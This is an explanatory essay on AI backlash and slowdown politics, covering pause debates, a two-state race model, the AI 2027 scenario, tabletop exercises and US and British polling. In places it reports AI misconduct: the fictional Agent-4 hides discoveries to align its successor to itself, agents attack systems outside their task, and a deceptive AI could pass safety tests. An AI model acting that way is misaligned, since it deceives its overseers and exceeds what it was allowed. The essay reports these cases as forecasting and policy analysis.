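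Some movements can change course because their results are visible. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design and then to speed limits because they could see from the number of deaths what still needed fixing. But nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a law has prevented, so a movement to restrict AI may celebrate false victories. Leicht gives the example of companies withdrawing advanced models from the public but still using them internally.

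Arguments about misaligned AI are complicated, so Leicht expects the movement's organizers to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those causes are easier to explain and could soon take over its agenda. Organizers might also discredit existing support if politicians came to think that wealthy donors had manufactured it. Leicht would rather see narrow groups that speak for their own members, such as artists who care about copyright.

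But experts could still write the rules. In the 2023 debate, Alexander reports, the activist Holly Elmore argued that campaigners should take their case to the public because most people in Western countries already disliked AI. Broad public pressure could give experts the political backing they lack, and the experts could put the details in regulations that officials update every year. Another participant, David Manheim, proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would let small systems through easily and examine frontier models for signs of danger. A movement can demand such an agency without taking a position on the right number of operations.

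Leicht's own evidence gives this reply some support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn among others. Those opponents only had to stop a bill, so they did not need to agree on how to regulate AI. Writing a good law is harder, and a politician who expects voters to reward any "AI regulation" has little reason to prefer a useful law to a useless one.

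Leicht's advice not to build a movement has become less relevant because a backlash has grown around data centers and other grievances. He told ChinaTalk that members of the next Congress would feel they had to do something about AI but did not yet know what. Having detailed proposals ready is therefore valuable, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* was partly an attempt to supply them. Leicht also thought that some good safety policies needed only officials who were alert to the danger, and that several senior officials already were because of fears about cyberattacks.

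### Harm from the controls themselves

A halt that targeted the right activity and kept its rules up to date would still need enforcement, which gets harder over time. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer will need only one such chip after a little over eight years. If a halt slowed the improvement to 1.7-fold a year, reaching that point would take about 17 years. Better chips would shorten both periods. According to Alexander, governments must then either extend their controls to ordinary computers or accept that the halt will end.

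Critics fear the first of these outcomes most. Whoever can decide which computers may run, and for what purpose, has power over much more than AI research. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if the world enforced a global pause, and the risk from alignment failure at only 1 or 2 percent. At those odds, the pause would add far more risk than it removed, even if it eliminated the alignment risk completely. But Gan's scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and there the same pause could easily be worth it. People disagree about controls largely because they disagree about how dangerous AI is without them.

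Manheim replied that Belrose's estimate lumped together very different institutions, such as a world body with its own army that monitors chip production and an ordinary treaty with inspectors. Countries limited the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. Belrose accepted that a standard treaty might be possible but thought an effective pause would very likely need something stronger. Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly, because treaties usually fail by never being signed or by not working. Ordinary people who dislike AI would also turn against a ban once it affected their laptops.

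Doing nothing may not keep power dispersed either. In Alexander's account of the debate, Quintin Pope argued that AI concentrates power by default because it gives rulers and companies servants more loyal than humans. Pope opposed rules that would channel AI into a few supposedly safer firms, but supported rules that helped small laboratories catch up or limited the uses of AI that centralize power. Helping small laboratories conflicts with the aim of slowing AI, because many small laboratories are harder to inspect than a few large companies, though they are also harder for any one ruler to control.

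Governments could also keep a halt in place long after it had served its purpose. Matthew Barnett pointed to the ban on nuclear tests above ground, which was supposed to be temporary, and to nuclear regulation so strict that plant construction almost ceased. Alexander added that a Californian a century ago would have thought only a police state could stop people building houses. If regulators treated AI the way California treats housing, they might hold it back for decades without anyone having decided to. Alexander estimated about a 20 percent chance that AI would destroy the world, but over a 50 percent chance that a world without AI would end in death or severe decline within a century. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help.

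Drastic controls would be hardest to defend if AI turned out to develop like earlier technologies, with gradual effects that governments could deal with as they appeared. A halt would then have held back medicines and economic growth for nothing. The mistake might also be hard to discover, because nobody would have built the models that were thought to be dangerous. Controls that let companies continue unless tests find a problem are less likely to cause this mistake, although Alexander notes that a deceptive enough AI might pass the tests.

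### The case for slowing down anyway

In December 2022, before the debate, Grace had complained that people who worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down much too quickly. She said they put enormous effort into alignment research despite the huge obstacles they saw there, but treated the obstacles to a slowdown as reasons not to try. She did not claim to know that any particular slowdown was wise, though her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think about the details before they gave up.

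Grace suspected that some opponents of a slowdown treated any force above zero as if it were unlimited. They count a halt that cannot last forever as no halt at all, and they call a rule worthless if some projects can evade it. The same objection could be made against several of Belrose's warnings. Belrose expects a pause in Western countries to produce illegal laboratories, drive the least careful researchers abroad and let companies that operate legally exploit loopholes. Even if all of this happened, AI could still advance more slowly. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if enough research moved, or if it moved to people who were much more reckless.

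Grace also counts measures short of a worldwide halt as slowing down, such as funding cuts, a shift of researchers toward safer work, and limits on particular kinds of system until someone can show they are safe. Biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organized their own moratorium and then replaced it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. This suggests that a halt can end without collapsing. Commercial incentives also don't always push a technology forward as fast as possible. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

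The 2023 debate narrowed the disagreement about overhang more than its tone suggested. In the comments under Belrose's essay, Manheim accused her of attacking a straw man. He agreed that temporarily stopping and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said nobody was advocating that. He wanted governments to first monitor compute and enforce existing laws, then negotiate lasting international limits. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not guarantee that anything will follow it. If the international limits never came, the world would be left with the partial pause she had warned about.

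The participants also argued over precedents. Gerald Monroe thought the spread of nuclear weapons showed that countries would not give up a technology this powerful, while Manheim cited successful limits on nuclear arms, human cloning and ozone-damaging chemicals. After the debate, Manheim thought a full moratorium would be harder than he had expected. According to Alexander, he also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little was about values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and many of the others would change their minds if they saw good evidence that particular systems were safe.

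Some of that evidence is now available, and it does not clearly favor either side. Belrose argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers with nothing stronger to study than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and that researchers had done poor work before they had capable models to test. Later models have given them much more to study. But she also thought alignment was already going well, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of agents that attacked systems unrelated to their task. Researchers could hardly have learned about that behavior from GPT-4, but they might have been better prepared for it with more time.

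Leicht criticizes both mass movements and indefinite pauses, but he told ChinaTalk that a modest, coordinated slowdown could be a good idea, with developers moving some compute from training stronger models to serving customers. A backlash against AI at work would push developers to move compute from serving customers back to training.

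## Race models and scenarios: when rivalry overrides public resistance

Even if voters want AI to slow down, their government may refuse because it thinks a rival would then reach superintelligence first. Researchers have studied this problem using game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), written scenarios, and tabletop exercises in which people play the governments and companies. These methods show what follows from a set of assumptions, not what will happen.

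### A race between two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one ahead of the other. Each state decides once whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if the other races.

In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has none. The 15 percent figure was informed by surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. A safe win gives the winner 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing is just as good) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C, which can be greater than 1.

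When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the size of the lead and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds as much as if its lead were 0.15 larger.

Roussel and colleagues then work out how large C must be before a state does better by pausing. If its rival pauses, the condition is

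C ≥ (W / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival races, the condition is

C ≥ (0.85 · W / 0.15) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) · q − 1

A moratorium is in each state's own interest when C meets the first condition for both. A mutual race may still be stable, in which case the states have to trust each other enough to pause together. If C also meets the second condition for at least one state, the race is no longer stable and both pause.

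Suppose the United States leads China by 0.1, σ is 0.1 and W is 1. The United States then has a 73 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause. Suppose also that both governments think losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 1. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese second.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.44 |
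| **United States races** | 0.65, −0.06 | 0.47, 0.08 |

If the United States and China both race, the United States wins safely 62 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.85). Subtracting 0.15 for the 15 percent chance of disaster leaves it with an expected payoff of 0.47. China does better by racing whatever the United States does. The United States would rather pause if China did, but since China will race, the United States races too. Both end up worse off than if they had both paused.

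### Backlash in one country and in both

Leaders act on how harmful they think a loss of control would be, and backlash can change that judgment. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same value for this harm, C, but they suggest an extension in which each state has its own belief, and the same payoffs can be used to try it. If frightened voters make a government take the loss of control more seriously, that government's C rises.

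| Cost perceived in the US | Cost perceived in China | Stable outcome | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both race | 15% |
| 3 | 1 | Both race | 15% |
| 5 | 1 | US pauses, China races | 9% |
| 1 | 3 | Both pause or both race | 0 or 15% |
| 3 | 3 | Both pause or both race | 0 or 15% |
| 5 | 3 | Both pause | 0 |

American backlash alone has no effect here until it pushes the perceived cost above 4.3. Beyond that, the United States pauses while China keeps racing, and China's chance of winning rises from 27 to 62 percent. The risk of catastrophe still falls, because the United States wins the rest of the time despite pausing. But if China were less careful, so that a Chinese win carried more than about a 31 percent risk of losing control while an American win still carried 15 percent, the American pause would make catastrophe more likely.

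Fear in China makes more difference in this example. If China's perceived cost rises to 3 while American opinion stays the same, a mutual pause becomes possible, because the United States was already willing to pause if China did.

Much of the backlash is about jobs and electricity bills, however, and people angry about those may not fear a loss of control. Their anger works more like a penalty on a government for racing, whoever wins. In the first table, a penalty of about 0.19 on the United States government would be enough to make it pause, but China would still race. A penalty of about 0.17 on the Chinese government alone would lead both countries to pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, although a ruling party is also playing a game at home to stay in power. Their model leaves out this domestic game, where backlash has most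 of its effect.

They argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023, and cite the open letters, international summits and government AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but C measures the harm relative to the value of winning. A frightening demonstration of AI's power also makes AI look more valuable. If officials double their estimates of both the harm and the value of winning, C stays the same and so does their decision.

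The thresholds are also very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the perceived cost at which both countries pause from 4.3 to 1.4. Since σ partly represents doubt that superintelligence is possible, a pause gets harder to sustain as superintelligence looks more achievable. Roussel and colleagues also expect that pausing would be rational in fewer cases with more countries.

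### The asymmetry objection

Critics of a moratorium often have in mind a pause by the United States alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after thousands of people called for a ban.

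The objection is stronger because China is building its own chip supply, with Huawei designing chips and SMIC manufacturing them. American companies have an advantage in computing power partly because the best chips are scarce and the United States restricts their export. If backlash stops Americans from building data centers while Chinese factories improve, the United States uses up an advantage it may not be able to win back.

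One reply is that a country with a large lead has enough of a margin to slow down. The model supports this but also shows a drawback. The table keeps σ at 0.1 and W at 1.

| Size of lead | Leader's chance of winning if it alone pauses | Cost at which the leader pauses even if the follower races | Cost at which the follower pauses if the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
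| 0.2 | 62% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.2, the United States can pause alone and still be more likely to win than China. But the further behind China is, the more it could gain by racing during the pause. A large lead therefore means that the United States gives up less by slowing down, but also that China is less likely to follow.

The other reply is that China might slow down when the United States does. Some of this could happen without any decision in Beijing, because Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to borrow or steal. China's leaders might also choose to slow down. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that they share American worries about disruption and loss of control, and that they have a further reason to want a deal because they are losing the race and an enforced tie would improve their position.

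Suppose a treaty brought the two countries level, giving each a 50 percent chance of a safe win. With a perceived cost of 1, China would get 0.50 by keeping the treaty and 0.44 by racing, so it would keep the treaty. The United States would get 0.50 by keeping it and 0.65 by cheating, if cheating restored its old odds, so it would cheat unless its perceived cost rose above about 2.1. American backlash could raise it that far. An increase from 1 to 3 had no effect in the earlier example, but with this treaty on offer it would make a mutual pause stable.

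In rough outline, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, move existing chips into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same time. The project recognizes that politicians may not agree to this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

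Rivals have also slowed down without a treaty before. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht points out that nuclear power stopped growing in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident, and that the Soviet Union became warier after Chernobyl, although both superpowers badly wanted the technology. This suggests that a frightened public can overcome rivalry at home. But the accidents were seven years apart and each country reacted to its own, so they provide little evidence about whether a follower will copy a leader that slows down.

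### Protest and power in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a government might press on despite public anger. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. It draws on existing trends, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a prediction and recommend neither of its two endings.

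Opposition starts early in the story but achieves little at first. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI system that can do remote office work, and 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the company while 25 percent approve. The White House knows that AI is unpopular but believes slowing down would mean a catastrophic loss to China. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on the race.

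In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The public had never heard of Agent-4 because OpenBrain used it only internally. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The administration sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Safety researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4.

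In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. Slowing down without losing the lead would require sabotaging the Chinese project or negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme. A few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. In November, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favor talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. Later, politicians with AI advisers look after displaced workers so well that most people are happy to be replaced, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

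In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its members' own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who find that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries so that it can align the next model to itself. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent replacement. The slowdown is modest by ordinary standards, since the new model still speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The slowdown also concentrates power. To protect the lead, the President effectively closes the projects of five other American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

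The backlash is the same in both endings up to the vote, and two changed votes would reverse the result. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore no evidence that backlash works. It does suggest that public pressure could matter most where the people in charge are already divided and frightened. Public anger achieves little else in the scenario. People cannot agree on what they want, and Congress passes only a few payments to workers who have lost their jobs.

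The race ending reverses the usual pattern in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the leader has room to pause and the follower is tempted to race. In the story, China is behind and begs for a treaty, and the United States refuses. The refusal would be explained if the United States expected little harm from losing control. With the numbers in the first payoff table, it keeps racing even against a rival that has paused if it puts that harm below about 0.4. A committee that thinks a few quick fixes have removed most of the danger would act much the same way. China, meanwhile, is too far behind in compute to expect to win, and fears what a victorious United States would do.

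### Could leaders ignore lost jobs?

Leicht's prediction of a crackdown once AI hits workers hard is also an objection to *AI 2027*. Leicht thinks the Trump administration has campaigned too much on jobs to press on as the scenario's leaders do. By October 2027 in the scenario, AI does a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. Leicht told ChinaTalk in 2026 that even a rise of this size could become a political crisis. The reaction would be especially strong if young graduates could not find their first office jobs, because so many voters have children in that position. A single story about 20,000 layoffs might trigger the crisis.

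Workers have already blocked automation on a smaller scale, despite the argument that the country had to keep up with foreign rivals. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht describes how a dockworkers' union stopped a push to automate American ports, although rival countries had already automated theirs. The workers threatened by AI are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers. But officials in *AI 2027* believe the country's survival depends on superintelligence, and nobody in Washington believed that about ports.

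Leicht also doubts that a government could avoid the conflict by keeping AI in the laboratory. If AI is valuable enough to race for, the government will want it throughout the armed forces and the economy. Otherwise, China could pause development of stronger models, deploy the ones it already has, and gain an advantage. The government would therefore need to deploy AI widely, and voters would feel the effects.

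This makes it hard to believe that leaders would simply ignore the public, but the leaders in *AI 2027* at least offer help to workers while they keep racing. A president could even fulfill Leicht's prediction by banning deployment while allowing frontier training to continue.

Later revisions to the *AI 2027* forecast also help Leicht's case. Notes added in 2025 explain that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for human-level AI at publication, that their median estimates were somewhat later, and that a July update moved the forecast back by about a year and a half. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. In *AI 2027*, no presidential election falls between the October backlash and the arrival of superintelligence that December. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 instead, the 2028 election comes first, and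 an opposition candidate could win it on a promise to slow AI.

Another revision, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes slowing down harder by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. If OpenBrain slowed down, it would lose its lead to them even sooner than to China. Backlash against one company, such as a boycott or a scandal over a leaked memo, could give the lead to another. A federal rule covering all three would avoid this, although the rivalry with China would remain.

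### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises let people make that committee's choice themselves. The best-known AI race game, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours, and its designers tried and failed to make it much shorter. Facilitators have run it dozens of times since 2020.

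RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, runs a series of games called Day After AGI. Players act as the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee. They face a sudden crisis caused by advanced AI, discuss options prepared by their staffs, and recommend a response to the President. RAND published a report on four runs of one of these crises.

These exercises can show which options officials consider and which they have forgotten to prepare. They are much weaker evidence about backlash, because the standard teams in Intelligence Rising and the roles in RAND's committee include no voters. Players can imagine an angry public or hear about one from a facilitator, but nobody can vote them out. Players who choose to race have therefore not necessarily overridden public resistance, and those who slow down may be reacting to the crisis itself. Counting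 how often players did either would mostly measure how people weigh danger against rivalry without public pressure.

An exercise's instructions can also determine much of its result. Organizers of the AI Futures Project's exercises have sometimes made one government far more competent and more frightened of AI than they expect it to be in reality, which makes a slowdown much more likely. A fairer test of backlash would run the same crisis twice with similar players, once as usual and once with a team that plays Congress and the voters and can block funding or vote out the President.

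## What surveys and survey experiments show about public demands

Surveys can help fill the gap left by exercises that have no voters in them, by measuring people's stated opinions, how important they consider an issue, and what they do about it. Americans' opinion of AI is strongly negative, but few treat it as a leading issue, and most of those who act are fighting data centers.

### Opinion on data centers and the pace of AI

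In March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 American adults whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48 percent strongly opposed it, 23 percent somewhat opposed it, and 27 percent were in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to local nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

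Other pollsters have found similar opposition. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, 65 percent of 3,200 adults were opposed when asked almost the same question. In a Heatmap Pro poll of 2,045 registered voters in August, reported by TechRadar (2026), 75 percent were opposed, and strong support had fallen from 13 to 4 percent in a year. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), about two-thirds opposed new data centers in the United States as a whole.

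Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. The table combines two YouGov (2026) polls for The Economist, a Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a survey by the polling center AP-NORC described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
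|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Opinion probably did not soften between the two YouGov polls. The answers in the first add up to 100 percent, while those in the second leave out the 12 percent of people who chose none of the three options. Among those who chose one in the later poll, YouGov (2026), 74 percent said "too fast".

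Survey respondents who say AI is moving "too fast" may mean layoffs, chatbots in schools or the training of stronger models, and may not want any of these halted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped. CNBC polling quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found that nearly 55 percent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement want companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent favor a pause.

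Regulation is more popular than a pause. In October, the progressive polling project Navigator found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more of it, up six points since December 2025, and only 12 percent wanted less. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that people most trust experts independent of both government and the industry to regulate AI. This gives some support to Elmore's argument that the public could push for regulation while experts write the rules. But "more regulation" could mean anything from warning labels to a license for training frontier models, so a politician could satisfy most of these people without restricting AI research.

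AI experts are far more optimistic than the public about some of its effects. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. According to The Next Web (2026), 73 percent of the experts but only 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. An official who relies on expert advice could therefore underestimate how angry people will be about jobs.

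### The harms people name

In an April follow-up, Gallup asked people to explain their views on local data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution. About a fifth worried about traffic, land and other aspects of local life, and a similar share worried about higher bills or other costs. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself. A vote against a data center is therefore usually a poor guide to the voter's views on AI safety.

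When pollsters ask about AI in general, people worry more about work and relationships than about losing control of AI. In a June 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 people, 72 percent agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities and 73 percent that it threatened human connection. People also worry about loss of control when asked about it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

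These worries suggest different policies. Pollsters rarely ask people to connect their worries to policies, so the table lists the policies that fit each worry most directly.

| Worry | Evidence | Policy that fits | Likely effect on frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, water, noise | 71% oppose a local data center | Limits on construction | Slower growth in compute |
| Lost jobs | 72% expect fewer opportunities | Limits on AI at work | Small, or faster research if companies shift compute to it |
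| Children and relationships | 73% see a threat to human connection | Age limits, rules for companion chatbots | Almost none |
| Loss of control | About 80% rate human control highly important | Tests and limits on training and internal use | Direct |

People who support a pause want it for different reasons. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies public views of business, asked supporters which concern they would most like a pause to address. Data privacy and security came first (21 percent), followed by safety, loss of control or AI causing harm (20 percent) and accuracy (16 percent). A government could fix the privacy and accuracy problems fairly well, and much of the support for a pause could then disappear before anyone had made progress on alignment.

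More hopefully, anger about everyday harms could produce rules that also help with larger dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age restrictions, and tests before release would still miss models that companies use only internally.

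### Has fear of losing control fallen?

Some campaigners claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. They cite a Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. If this were true, public support for the most relevant kind of slowdown would have fallen sharply just as AI became more dangerous.

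There is good reason to doubt the reported two-year fall. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, cite the foundation's own report for nearly the opposite finding, that concern has held steady at around 60 percent. A single survey in June 2025 also could not show a two-year fall without an earlier poll to compare it with, and the comparison would mean little unless both polls asked the same question in the same way.

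Two Verasight surveys illustrate how much wording matters. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 percent of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". In the June 2026 survey, 48 percent agreed that they worried about losing control over decisions that affected their own lives. The first question was about society and the second was personal, so the 37-point gap doesn't show that concern fell. The 85 percent also includes 27 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without them, the figure is 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Trippenbach and colleagues give.

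### Salience before and after the election

Gallup's best-known measure of salience is an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, so AI counts only if people think of it themselves. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone in July 2026, 28 percent named economic problems, 28 percent poor leadership, and 12 percent immigration. AI has no category of its own, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", drew less than half a percent. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, that category was still at 1 percent or less in September.

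Some people who worry about AI might have said "unemployment" or "energy" instead. But between January and July, no more than 3 percent of respondents named unemployment in any month, and no more than 1 percent named energy. Even if all those answers had been about AI, the total for AI would have been no more than about 5 percent in any month. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, 20 percent of Americans call AI the country's most important problem after the leak about Agent-4.

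AI is clearly becoming a policy priority for more Americans, though a person can call it a priority without thinking it is the country's worst problem. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) reports that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December. AI still ranked far behind the cost of living and jobs.

Polls after the November 2026 elections fit this pattern. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that respondents also ranked AI companies and data centers with health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. In an exit poll for Climate Power, a campaign group, Democrats had a 21-point advantage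 on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). That advantage is useful to the party, but voters can prefer one party on an issue and still choose their representative for other reasons.

An issue's low salience matters less when people can vote on it directly. Opponents of data-center development won 40 of 41 local measures in November. A resident who came to vote because of the cost of living could also vote against a data center without deciding which mattered more. None of those measures let people vote on how much compute a company uses for automated research, so that still depends on politicians, who hear far more about prices.

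### From opinion to action

People who dislike AI do not always act on it, and participation has varied by issue. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning against the risk of extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. Elsewhere in the United States, officials have had to move meetings about data centers outdoors because the crowds would not fit inside.

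Signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day, so these numbers do not measure the same commitment. Opponents of a data center also have an easier task, because they know where the building would go, which officials will decide and when the hearing is, and they can win outright. People who fear a loss of control have to ask national governments for something that no government has yet done. No council has the power to hold hearings on frontier training, but if one did, the hearings might draw a larger crowd than PauseAI has.

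Fear for one's own job does not reliably lead to political action either. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected a threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This counts against Miller's expectation that displaced professionals would organize quickly, though people may see job loss differently once many of their colleagues have lost their jobs too.

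### What experiments add

A survey experiment can test whether an argument changes minds by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. An ordinary poll can't show this, because people who already agree with the argument may differ from everyone else in many ways. Few experiments have tested the arguments that matter most for a slowdown.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* ranked messages about AI against each other. In the study, 1,063 American adults each answered 15 questions on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Because people had to choose, a theme could finish last even if it would persuade many of them on its own.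 The study also measured what people think would move them rather than what actually moves them. None of the six themes was the environment or electricity bills, so the results cannot explain the anger over data centers.

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, designed a closer test with eight conditions. In its March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms before researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. The scores rank the harms but do not show how many people each message persuaded. If the trial kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and two groups would have to differ by roughly seven percentage points on a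 yes-or-no question for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. The two studies used different methods in different countries, and the American one did not include an environmental message. Extinction came last in both. Still, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms.

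Short timelines seem to have surprisingly little effect on which policies people support. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected AI to transform the economy by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with the date assigned at random. An earlier date made little difference to support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. In Jedlička's social singularity, anticipation could shorten the delay in political feedback. If people respond this weakly to forecasts, that anticipation may have to come from something more vivid than a predicted date.

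### The argument about China

Researchers have published little comparable work on the argument that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, although presidents are more likely to use it than any other. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary polls, in which public support for the argument is fairly weak. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was a highly important goal for AI policy, while about 8 in 10 said the same of human control. JUST Capital found that 33 percent would see more competition from Chinese models as a major problem if AI development paused, and 40 percent said the same of the United States losing its technological or military dominance. Among daily AI users, the figures were 46 and 45 percent, but 72 percent of this group also said a slowdown would make them trust AI models more.

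Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a July 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving ahead as fast as possible. The wording was one-sided, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. None of these polls shows how opinion would change if a president spent months warning that a particular law would let China win. An experiment could at least test the immediate effect of that warning by giving it to half the respondents before asking all of them about the law.

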